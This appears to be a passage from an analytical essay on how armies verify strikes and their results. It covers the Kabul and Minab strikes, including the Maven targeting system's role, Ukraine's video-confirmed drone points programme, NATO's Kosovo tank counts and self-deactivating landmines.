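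Training like that given to West Point cadets might reduce over-trust, but it would do little to help an officer ordered to check only that the target is a man. Küsters and Conradie mainly blame institutions and incentives, and argue that armies have set up human oversight in ways that make genuine control unlikely.

Army records could help separate the two explanations. If the written rules required a full examination and computer logs show that officers spent 20 seconds, the officers fell short of the policy, either because they trusted the system too much or because they were under pressure for more targets. If the rules required only a check of the target's sex, the officers did what the army asked. Minutes of the decision to approve Lavender's lists would show whether commanders had seen the 10 percent figure and understood how many people it represented. The army could also test officers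 by adding names it knew to be wrong and giving them the time and evidence to find the errors. Officers who still approved those names would be showing automation bias.

Outsiders have none of these records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. But Abraham's sources did say that the army still thought verifying senior targets was worth an officer's time, and still assessed the damage after striking them. If the same officers worked on both senior and junior targets, their habits can't explain why junior targets were checked less, which suggests that policy was the main cause. Senior militants were also fewer, though, and the army had tracked them for years, so they would have been easier to check.

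## Kabul in 2021 and Minab in 2026: strikes that people had approved

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts watched the wrong man on live video for about eight hours. On 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, that a US intelligence database still listed as a military site. People approved both strikes, having misread the video in Kabul and relied on an old record in Minab. An AI-enabled targeting system processed that record without correcting it.

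### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport during the US evacuation. Commanders expected another attack and had intelligence that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. On the morning of 29 August, analysts saw a white Corolla near a building they had linked to Islamic State, and drones followed it through the city.

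The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts, ran errands and later loaded containers of water into the car to bring home. The analysts thought the containers held explosives. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, the commander in charge approved the strike, and a drone fired one Hellfire missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children.

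Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for US operations in the region, announced that day that it had removed an imminent threat to the airport. It cited "significant secondary explosions" as evidence that the car had carried a large amount of explosives. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the argument three days later and called the strike "righteous".

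A missile that hits a car bomb would be expected to cause a second explosion, but it can also cause one by igniting fuel or a gas cylinder. The claim also came from the organisation that had carried out the strike, so it was not an independent check. In an independent investigation, reporters from The New York Times went to the house, interviewed relatives and colleagues, and obtained security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling containers with water at his office. Weapons experts who examined the evidence for the newspaper found no sign of a large second blast, such as collapsed walls. On 17 September, a week after the article appeared, Centcom's commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted that the strike had been a mistake and had killed ten civilians.

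Military analysts had suspected this much sooner. The New York Times later sued for the records and reported in 2023 that analysts had noted possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. Within about three hours, they had assessed that at least three children were dead. Milley publicly defended the strike three days later. Good video therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate public account. This also matters for armies that confirm kills on video, such as Ukraine's.

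### What the inspector general found

In November 2021, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that he had found no violation of the law of war in the strike. He blamed errors in execution, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice.

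Eight hours of observation did not reveal the mistake, and an invented example shows how watching for longer can make such a mistake worse. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a driver is a bomber. Over the day he does five ambiguous things, such as loading a container, and the analysts judge each to be three times as likely from a bomber as from an innocent driver. The five judgments multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, so the analysts now think the chance is about 71 percent. If an innocent driver was just as likely to do each of these things, the chance is still 1 percent. With more hours of video, the analysts would see more ambiguous events and become more confident without good reason.

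Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, including assigning a person or team to challenge the prevailing interpretation. He also recommended better information sharing among the people involved in a strike and a review of how they check for civilians beforehand.

A designated sceptic could help by asking how many innocent drivers would have behaved the same way. But in Skitka's flight simulation, adding a second crew member who watched the same display made no difference. A sceptic in Kabul would also have needed other evidence, such as information about who worked at the buildings Ahmadi visited.

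### When nobody identifies the dead

The truth about the Kabul strike emerged because reporters could reach the house and relatives could name the dead. In remote areas, an armed force may kill people it never identifies, and whoever keeps the records still has to classify them.

*The Drone Papers* (2015), which The Intercept published from leaked military documents, describes a US special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Airstrikes there killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The documents recorded others as "enemy killed in action". According to The Intercept's anonymous source, the military applied this label to unidentified men unless evidence later showed that they had not been fighters.

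These leaked documents are partial and cover a single campaign. They do not show how many of the unintended dead were civilians, and some were probably fighters travelling with the target. The claim that "enemy" was the default depends heavily on the source's explanation of the slides.

If the source is right, the records would have made the campaign look more precise than it was. Let *c* be the true share of civilians among the dead, and *q* the chance that someone later proves that a dead civilian was a civilian. The records then show a civilian share of *c* × *q*. If half of the dead are civilians and investigators identify one in ten of them, the recorded share is 5 percent, and if nobody investigates, it is zero.

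The US Army's first damage report on Patriot had the same defect, since it counted a warhead as destroyed unless someone found damage on the ground. Changing the default to "civilian" would only reverse the error by counting unidentified fighters as civilians. A category for "unknown" avoids both mistakes and shows commanders how much they have not checked.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, on land that had once belonged to the base. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), teachers heard that morning that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. Many pupils were still there when the missiles hit at around 10:45, the time the provincial governor gave in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

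Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 staff members. Airwars puts the full toll at 157 to 168. Some figures from Iranian officials are 175 or higher.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Of the countries fighting in the war, only the United States uses Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a video the newspaper verified shows one hitting the neighbouring base. In September a UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to hold US forces responsible, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

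The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that he didn't think "it was us". In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its full report, although officials said it had been almost complete for several months.

Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials. The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on interviews with people directly involved. They said two Tomahawks had struck the building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify the number.

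### A record that nobody updated

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, had passed the building to Centcom labeled as a military target. Centcom officers then created the coordinates for the strike. The New York Times reported that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances and a sports field beside walls painted blue and pink.

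Officials told Bloomberg that at least one American analyst had logged changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Anyone who later consulted that database would have found only the old classification.

The age of the targeting material is less clear. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) recounts a CNN report from July that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* instead cites a report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with images from 2018, which already showed play markings and painted walls. Either the military's images were older than that, or they showed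 the school and nobody recognised it.

The United States had made a similar mistake without any AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### What people reviewed before the strike

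When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery. Former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that reviewers also normally look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks wrong, they can ask for software to check satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

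CNN's sources said that the targeting systems had shown users warnings that some records were old and needed another review. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Analysts had updated records for mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later.

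This order makes sense for hitting a missile launcher, which may have moved since the last image. It is less suitable for protecting civilians, because a building can become a school while its location stays the same, so the coordinates at Minab could be accurate and the target still wrong.

The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm were another possible check. The Biden administration expanded them after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut them by roughly 90 percent, leaving one person out of ten at Centcom. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

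The US military calls its sequence of assessments before an attack the "kill chain". It has traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of recognising a wrong target, only about 3 percent of wrong targets would get past all of them. But if all five consult the same database entry, the later reviewers may add almost nothing. A lawyer can correctly judge whether the Revolutionary Guard's navy is a lawful target without learning that the building is a school.

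The UN mission considered the failure to verify the target worse than negligence. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, and that the strike was a war crime. It also reported that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg and The New York Times instead emphasised the old classification. Both could have contributed, but the intelligence about the commander would have given planners a more specific reason to choose the site. CNN's report of the warnings, if accurate, supports the finding that people knew of a risk, though not necessarily a risk to this particular school.

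### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps officers plan and coordinate attacks. It grew out of Project Maven, an AI programme that the Pentagon started in 2017. The system can suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief told a Palantir conference that the system also helped officers in the Iran war find the best-placed unit for a strike and choose munitions.

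Before the war, staff using Maven took several minutes to do work on target lists that had once taken hours, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans made the final decisions about what to strike and when.

Some evidence links Maven to the Minab strike. People involved in the inquiry said that staff had entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, and that the site had become one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials also said that some Centcom personnel had relied on the system too much and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Because the Pentagon has not published its report, outsiders cannot check these statements against the records.

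No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned, created the false classification or decided to attack the school. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

Earlier accounts gave AI a smaller role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. These accounts fit the later evidence about where the error began, but they don't address whether people checked less because they were using Maven, as later accounts suggest.

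Speed can also increase the number of mistakes even if the system stays just as accurate. If one record in 1,000 is wrong, an attack on 100 targets has about a 10 percent chance of including a wrong one, and an attack on 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. To keep the risk the same, the reviewers would have to catch more errors as the list grew, but at Centcom they had less time.

They might still have had time for a basic check. If comparing a recent image with the database took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or ten hours each from 50 analysts. The DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands. The actual work would have taken longer, because planners considered more sites than they struck and some would have needed closer study. But the estimate suggests that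 they could have checked the final list, perhaps with a short delay.

### Where the fault lay

In Kabul, the cameras apparently worked, and there is no evidence that software misidentified Ahmadi. The analysts interpreted ordinary behaviour to fit a false expectation. At Minab, the false information was already in the database, and the most important human failure was that nobody with the power to remove the target checked that information.

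The staff who expected Maven to find stale data may have shown automation bias. In CNN's account, the commanders instead went ahead despite a correct warning from a machine, so greater distrust of machines would not have helped them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the databases but not in Maven, or if different people saw them. The warnings may also have been so common on the target list that the school's did not stand out.

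Lavender's reported errors in Gaza came partly from the program's own classifications of people, while Maven apparently passed on a classification that people had made years earlier. An officer looking at a recommended target on a screen might find it hard to tell a new inference from an old database entry, because both can look like the current result of a great deal of intelligence.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. How much they would have helped at Minab depends on which data they can access. Software that searched only the main database would have found a consistent record of a military site. It would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, newer satellite images or public information to discover the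 school.

### Who checked the result

A satellite image taken after the Minab strike would have shown a collapsed building at the intended coordinates, which counts as a success under a narrow definition of battle damage. As with the strikes on junior militants in Gaza, someone also had to find out who had been inside the building.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials in Bloomberg's account. Outside investigators had to establish this without the military's records. They had much less access than the reporters in Kabul, because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. Researchers compared satellite images, verified videos and spent months matching names to the dead. Iran's government also used the victims for propaganda, which gave outsiders a reason to check its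 figures carefully. Airwars' count was fairly close to the 168 that Iranian state media reported.

The Pentagon admitted its mistake in Kabul after 19 days, but more than seven months after Minab it had not published its findings. Congress was considering a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give a House committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The deadline would not help much if officials could keep describing the investigation as unfinished.

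## Ukraine's points system: kills confirmed on video

Ukraine rewards its drone units for hits they can prove on video. A unit earns points for each Russian soldier or vehicle it hits and spends the points on more drones and other equipment, so crews have a reason to film the results of their strikes. The videos can be good evidence that a vehicle burned, but they are weaker evidence that a soldier died, and they reveal little about strikes that no second drone filmed.

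### From a strike to a purchase

The programme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024. By April 2026 about 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units had joined, according to Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov in Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, EW systems and other equipment delivered to front* (2026).

A crew usually needs video from two drones to support a claim. A pilot steers a small attack drone through its camera until it explodes on the target, while a second drone watches from a distance. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, describes a crew that needed the attack drone's footage of its approach and a zoomed view of the destruction from the second drone. *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a May 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, also describes a rule requiring at least two supporting videos per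 claim.

The claim then goes through four steps:

1. The unit uploads its footage to Delta, the armed forces' digital map and reporting system. The record includes the coordinates, the time and the crew's number.
2. Analysts in Kyiv, outside the unit, watch the footage and classify the target as hit or destroyed.
3. The unit receives points. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, gives 12 for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one.
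4. The unit spends the points in an online shop, Brave1 Market, and the Ministry of Defence pays the manufacturer.

Brave1, the government agency that devised the competition, both verifies the hits and runs the shop. Units ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnia, roughly $300 million, in the first four months of 2026.

The second drone provides an independent check on the weapon but not on the unit, which often flies both drones and wants the points, so it is important that the analysts work outside the unit.

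Points give even a crew that trusts its weapon a reason to check the result. Crews gain no points for filming a miss, though, so the videos can show that many strikes worked but not what share of them did. A newer part of Delta might show how often drones miss, if crews log their failures as carefully as their hits. Ukrainian forces logged 1.8 million mission results there in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026).

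### What the totals count

The programme recorded 819,737 hits in 2025, or about 2,250 a day, according to Military Times. In May 2026 it recorded more than 181,000, or about 5,800 a day. These are the Ukrainian government's figures.

If analysts spent five minutes on each of the May hits, checking a day's footage would take about 480 hours, or 60 people working eight hours each. Checking the claims they rejected would take more time. A team of ten would have less than a minute per hit, so the quality of the check depends on staffing as well as on the rule about videos.

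Monthly hits almost doubled between January and June, from 105,798 to 200,218, according to Censor.NET's *Понад 6600 уражених ворожих цілей щодня фіксується в бойовій системі DELTA* (2026). Over the same months, reported casualties from drones fell from 29,572 to 27,072, or from 28 percent of all hits to 14 percent. The hit total also includes vehicles, weapons, shelters and Russian drones that Ukrainian units shot down. Much of the growth probably came from downed drones, of which the ministry had counted 408,000 by late October.

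Sources describe the 2025 casualty figures differently. *"Army of Drones Bonus" program delivers results*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists 240,000 soldiers as "killed or critically wounded". ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026) calls the same people "eliminated", which a reader would take to mean dead. Military Times describes nearly 240,000 strikes that "targeted" personnel, which could include strikes that injured nobody.

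By 25 October 2026, the ministry had counted about 302,000 killed or wounded that year, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026). The count's monthly figures for the spring are lower than those officials announced at the time. The first figure for May comes from Censor.NET's *Since start of year, Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy* (2026).

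| Month in 2026 | Casualties as first announced | Casualties in the October list | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | over 35,300 | 33,989 | about 3.7% |
| April | over 35,200 | 33,961 | about 3.5% |
| May | 31,530 | 30,548 | about 3.1% |

None of these announcements explains the change. Analysts most likely kept reviewing claims after the first announcement and removed duplicates or unsupported ones. That would fit a reduction of similar size in each month.

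The definition may also have changed. The programme began rewarding snipers and army aviation in the spring, and the October list covers only drones, so the first totals might have included some casualties from other weapons. But officials had attributed April's figure to drones. The October label, "killed or wounded", is also broader than the earlier "killed or seriously wounded", which should have raised the count rather than lowered it.

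### What a video can show

In April 2026 a drone from Ukraine's Spartan Brigade flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He saw it at the last moment, threw his hands above his head and began to run. Then the video cut out. A surveillance drone later filmed his motionless body and zoomed in on his face. The Washington Post watched both videos but could not verify them independently.

If genuine, the two videos are strong evidence that the man died, but they do not establish whether he was trying to surrender. International humanitarian law protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does not try to escape. Raised hands could be a surrender or a reflex, and running could be an escape or panic. The pilot had a moment to decide, and an analyst can replay the video without learning what the soldier intended. The two categories that analysts described to the BBC, "hit" and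 "destroyed", do not record whether a soldier was trying to surrender.

Footage taken only after a killing is worse evidence of a surrender. In November 2022, before the points system existed, a drone filmed the bodies of Russian soldiers in a yard near the village of Makiivka, eight of them lying in a row. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reports that ten soldiers had dropped to the ground to surrender when another opened fire on the Ukrainians. Someone who saw only the drone's video would know that the men were dead, but not that any had surrendered.

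The programme does give units a reason to take prisoners. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, an analyst says a capture earns ten times as many points as a kill. That reward can help only where a soldier can reach Ukrainian lines or someone can collect him.

It is also hard to tell whether a soldier is dead or injured. A man who lies still may be dead, unconscious or pretending, and one who crawls out of view may die an hour later. The programme avoids part of this problem by counting deaths and serious wounds together. The combined figure is less useful for estimating how many soldiers Russia has permanently lost, because some of the wounded may return to the front. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that this makes Ukraine's casualty reports difficult to interpret.

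Video seldom establishes who a person was. Uniforms and weapons can identify someone as a soldier if the picture is sharp enough, but they may be hard to see at night or under trees. The analysts in the 2021 Kabul strike watched a man for eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber. Ukraine's analysts also start with footage that units choose to submit. A crew that realised it had killed a civilian would have no reason to claim points, so the accepted videos cannot show how often crews kill civilians.

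The count leaves out real hits as well. Robert Brovdy, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that about 20 percent of hits go unconfirmed, for example when a building collapses on soldiers and nobody can see the bodies. Shevko's sources add that the attack drone's picture may fail just before impact, or the second drone may be busy directing artillery. There's no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out the false claims that inflate the total.

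### False and duplicate claims

In December 2024 one brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units. Neighbouring units could see the ranking and knew what had happened in the area, and they raised doubts. Yurii Butusov's *Destruction rating*, by a Ukrainian journalist who investigated the dispute, reports three kinds of error:

- The brigade had recorded the death of a single soldier several times.
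- It had recorded two assault groups of four men each as killed, although the video showed that this had not happened.
- It had recorded an armoured vehicle as destroyed when nothing had hit it.

At today's rates, those eight soldiers would be worth 96 points, more than two destroyed tanks.

Butusov attributed the errors to weak checking in the brigade and in Kyiv, where it was no longer clear who ran the verification team. Footage disproving the two assault-group claims already existed, but no reviewer had acted on it. Officials later deducted 300 points and let neighbouring units see each other's reports to cross-check them. Butusov still thought the brigade had been outstandingly effective, but he had an interest in defending the ranking because he had proposed the idea.

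Neighbouring units are useful checkers because they know the area and compete for the same drones, but that competition may also lead them to dispute honest claims. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. But Shevko recounts a joint attack after which two commanders each insisted that the other take credit for a contested vehicle.

False claims remained a problem in 2026. Brovdy said reviewers had rejected 40 of every 100 targets that some units submitted for April, according to dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*. He has since placed auditors at command posts to check claims before submission, and the auditors can send a pilot back to film the target again. Brovdy spoke of units inflating their results, but some rejected claims may have been real hits with poor footage.

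A high rejection rate shows that reviewers are catching bad claims, but not how many they miss. Suppose a unit submits 100 claims, 40 of them false, and reviewers catch nine in ten false claims while accepting all the true ones. They reject 36, and 4 of the 64 accepted claims (about 6 percent) are false. If only 10 of the 100 claims had been false, about 1 percent of the accepted claims would be false. The government could estimate the actual share by having a second team review a random sample of accepted claims without seeing the first team's verdicts.

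Crews can also earn points for real hits of little military value. The soldier who complained to the BBC about disputed credit said some units deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. This can make sense if the enemy might repair the vehicle, but the extra points for destroying it give crews a reason to attack even when the enemy would not.

The value of a target also affects what crews attack and record. Early in the programme, an infantryman was worth two or three points, and some crews chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close. Officials later raised the value in stages to 12. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports more than 18,000 soldiers "eliminated" by drones in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. Some of the increase may come from better filming and more units joining, so the figures do not show how much the killing itself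 increased.

Commanders are under pressure to produce numbers too. Brovdy told the BBC in April 2026 that drone operators had a direct order to kill more Russians each month than Russia can recruit, a number he put at 30,000, and that they had exceeded this target for four months. Meduza's *Наш план — убивать больше 30 тысяч человек в месяц* (2026) summarizes the interview. But the ministry's October list has fewer than 30,000 drone casualties for both January and February, even including the wounded. Brovdy may have been using earlier figures, or counting deaths from other weapons.

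Rewards for footage could also encourage people to fake it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian videos that use AI to show Russia capturing places it does not hold. Racurs' *Росіяни все більше використовують фейкові ШІ-відео захоплення українських сіл* (2026) reports that the institute found at least 35 suspect videos from June to August, and thought some units might be using them to convince their superiors that they had met deadlines. In one case, someone had added a soldier with a flag to footage from a reconnaissance drone. Investigators compared the footage with a satellite image and found that the soldier was three metres wide, according to The Insider's *Российские военные начали генерировать AI-«флаговтыки», чтобы отчитаться о якобы захваченных территориях*.

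These cases are Russian, and Brovdy says nobody can get fabricated or old footage through Ukraine's verification. He may be too confident, since the database once accepted kills that a brigade's own video contradicted. Faking a claim is probably harder when Delta received the video live or a neighbouring unit filmed the same place.

### NATO's tank count in Kosovo

NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 shows how far a count made from the air can differ from one made on the ground. When the bombing ended in June, American officials said it had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. In September, NATO reduced the figure to 93 after a study that combined wreckage with pilots' reports, cockpit video and other intelligence. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter found 14 destroyed tanks. They found evidence for 58 of the 744 strikes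 that NATO had listed as confirmed.

The ground count may be too low, because Serbian forces had time to remove damaged vehicles before the investigators arrived. The officer who led NATO's study said the search for wreckage was only one part of it. But Serbian troops had also built decoys, and a crew flying several kilometres up could hit one and film what looked like a destroyed tank. As with the Patriot claims of 1991, the number fell when people looked for physical evidence.

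Ukraine's drones film from much closer, and the second drone can stay to film the target burning, so there is no reason to assume errors as large as those in Kosovo. But Ukraine usually can't send inspectors to check, because many of the targets are behind Russian lines or in a zone between the armies that drones have widened to as much as 24 miles.

### When a drone loses its link

Jamming can break the radio link before an attack drone reaches its target. Some Ukrainian drones now use computer vision to lock on to a target and continue towards it without the operator, according to *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The pilot may see the drone lock on to a truck and then lose the picture. The drone may have hit the truck, missed it or hit a car that drove in front of it, and the pilot cannot tell which from the drone's own camera.

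A second drone then has to confirm the result alone. Jamming may break its link as well, but it can store the video and bring it home. The rule of two videos could still help if the second video came from another observer. If the rule only counted files, two clips that both end before the impact would satisfy it without confirming the result.

Confirming a kill with the second drone is harder when the attack drone also chooses its own target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes models that help drones detect targets independently within a set area. A person has at least seen and chosen the object that a locked-on drone attacks, but possibly nobody has when the drone searches by itself and has no link. A picture of burning wreckage would show that the drone hit something, but someone would also need a picture from before the strike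 to establish what it was.

Kills are harder to confirm at long range. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Hornet drones use AI to help find targets and can fly more than 160 kilometres. They can stay in contact with their operators through Starlink satellites, so the operators may receive video up to the impact but not after it. A small surveillance drone cannot follow them that far, so confirmation may have to wait for a satellite image, a later flight or a video from someone on the ground. Clément Molin, an outside analyst, had confirmed that about 150 vehicles were destroyed more than 20 kilometres behind the front, which he thought was about half of the total.

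A drone pilot told Shevko that missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind the front did not count when his unit couldn't confirm them. Fedorov has since announced plans to adjust points by the range of an attack to encourage deeper strikes. If longer strikes earn more, the programme will give the most points for the attacks that are hardest to verify. Relaxing the video rule for them would remove the check where it is most needed. It would probably be better to award points later, once other evidence arrives, or to reward units for long-range reconnaissance that can supply it.

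### Software that judges the footage

The government has more than 6,000 hits to review each day, which gives it a reason to automate the work. The analysts the BBC met were people, and no public account establishes that software now decides which claims earn points. The Ministry of Defence says that AI plays a role in the "assessment of engagement effectiveness", but that statement is about AI in strikes generally. Fedorov plans to improve the points system's video verification, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). This could mean AI, more staff or better tools.

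AI already searches for targets in Delta's video. Euromaidan Press reports that the AI analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70 percent of enemy targets. The 70 percent figure is for finding targets before an attack. Software that can recognise a tank cannot necessarily tell whether the tank still works, or whether a soldier on the ground is dead.

If software classified the results, the check would itself be a machine report, and it could make the same mistakes as the weapon. Ukraine trains AI models on the verified footage in Delta. Suppose analysts mistook some decoys for real tanks, and developers used those videos to train both a drone's target recognition and the software that scores its strikes. The drone might then attack a decoy, and the software might confirm a destroyed tank. The new video would enter the database as another verified example.

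AI would carry less risk in uses that leave the verdict to a person, such as comparing times and coordinates to find duplicate claims or flagging videos that end before the impact. If the software did give verdicts, people would have to review a random sample of the claims it accepted and rejected. To limit automation bias, they would need to judge the footage before seeing the software's answer.

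## Self-deactivating mines and the abort command: confirming that a weapon is off

Some landmines turn themselves off after a set time, so that nobody has to go back and find them. As with autonomous weapons, nobody approves each explosion, and armies have scattered these mines in large numbers. After the 1991 Gulf War, a clearance company in Kuwait reported finding almost 2,000 American mines that should have blown themselves up. Its staff could not tell by looking which ones might still explode. A crew that calls off a drone in flight can face the same doubt if the drone does not reply.

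### What the mines protocol requires

A self-destructing mine explodes on a timer. A self-deactivating mine stops working when it runs out of something essential, usually battery power. Its explosive remains, but the mine should no longer go off when a person or vehicle comes near. Many mines have both features, so the battery still runs down if the timer fails.

The main international standard for these features is *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which belongs to a UN convention on conventional weapons. Its technical annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

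- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- With the back-up self-deactivation feature, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

The same limits generally apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are in a marked and fenced area that troops monitor.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard. After 30 days, 1,000 are still on the ground. After 120 days, 10 of those still work, so a mine found then has a 1 percent chance of being live. The two features have disabled 99.9 percent of the mines, which greatly benefits people who live nearby. But the 10 live mines look exactly like the 990 dead ones, and a team that picked up all 1,000 by hand would handle every live one, so clearance teams have to treat each mine as live.

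The protocol sets no limit on how many of the 1,000 may still work between day 30 and day 120, so a team that starts on day 31 has to allow for all of them working.

The limits are also design standards for manufacturers, but nobody has to count the failures on a real battlefield. The limits cover only activated mines, so a mine that lands without arming does not count as a failure, even though it lies among the others. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar features only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figures.

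An army that scatters mines must record their estimated location, number and type, when it laid them, and how long their timers run. Without that record, someone who finds a mine cannot work out whether its timer should have expired.

### American mines in Kuwait

American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reviewed their use, and the Pentagon gave the auditors no evidence that the mines had killed, damaged or delayed any Iraqi forces.

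Most American self-destructing mines have timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and their batteries should run down within 120 days. The Pentagon said that 99.99 percent self-destruct as designed, and that the battery back-up is even more reliable. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none had remained live. If the true failure rate had been one in 22,000, a test of that size would have had about a 95 percent chance of leaving at least one live mine. The tests are good evidence that the failure rate is very low, at least on the proving ground.

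Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. It reported finding these unexploded American mines:

| Mine | Used in the whole war, according to the US military | Found by CMS in its sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| RAAM, anti-tank, fired by artillery | 432 | 746 |
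| ADAM, anti-personnel, fired by artillery | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

At the Pentagon's failure rate of one in 10,000, GAO calculated, all the mines used in the war should have left about 12 duds.

In its reply to GAO, the Department of Defense called CMS's data questionable. It said the company had misidentified some ordnance, confused the names of mine systems, and claimed to have found more RAAM mines than American forces had fired. It also objected that GAO had not clearly distinguished mines from other unexploded munitions, and had implied without evidence that American mines might have injured American troops.

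GAO answered that the Pentagon had offered no alternative data and had itself used the company's figures in a study of clearance costs. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its records thorough and accurate. GAO also said there was no way of knowing whether American mines had caused any of the casualties. The services attributed none to American mines, but they could not identify the type of mine or munition that caused 142 of the casualties.

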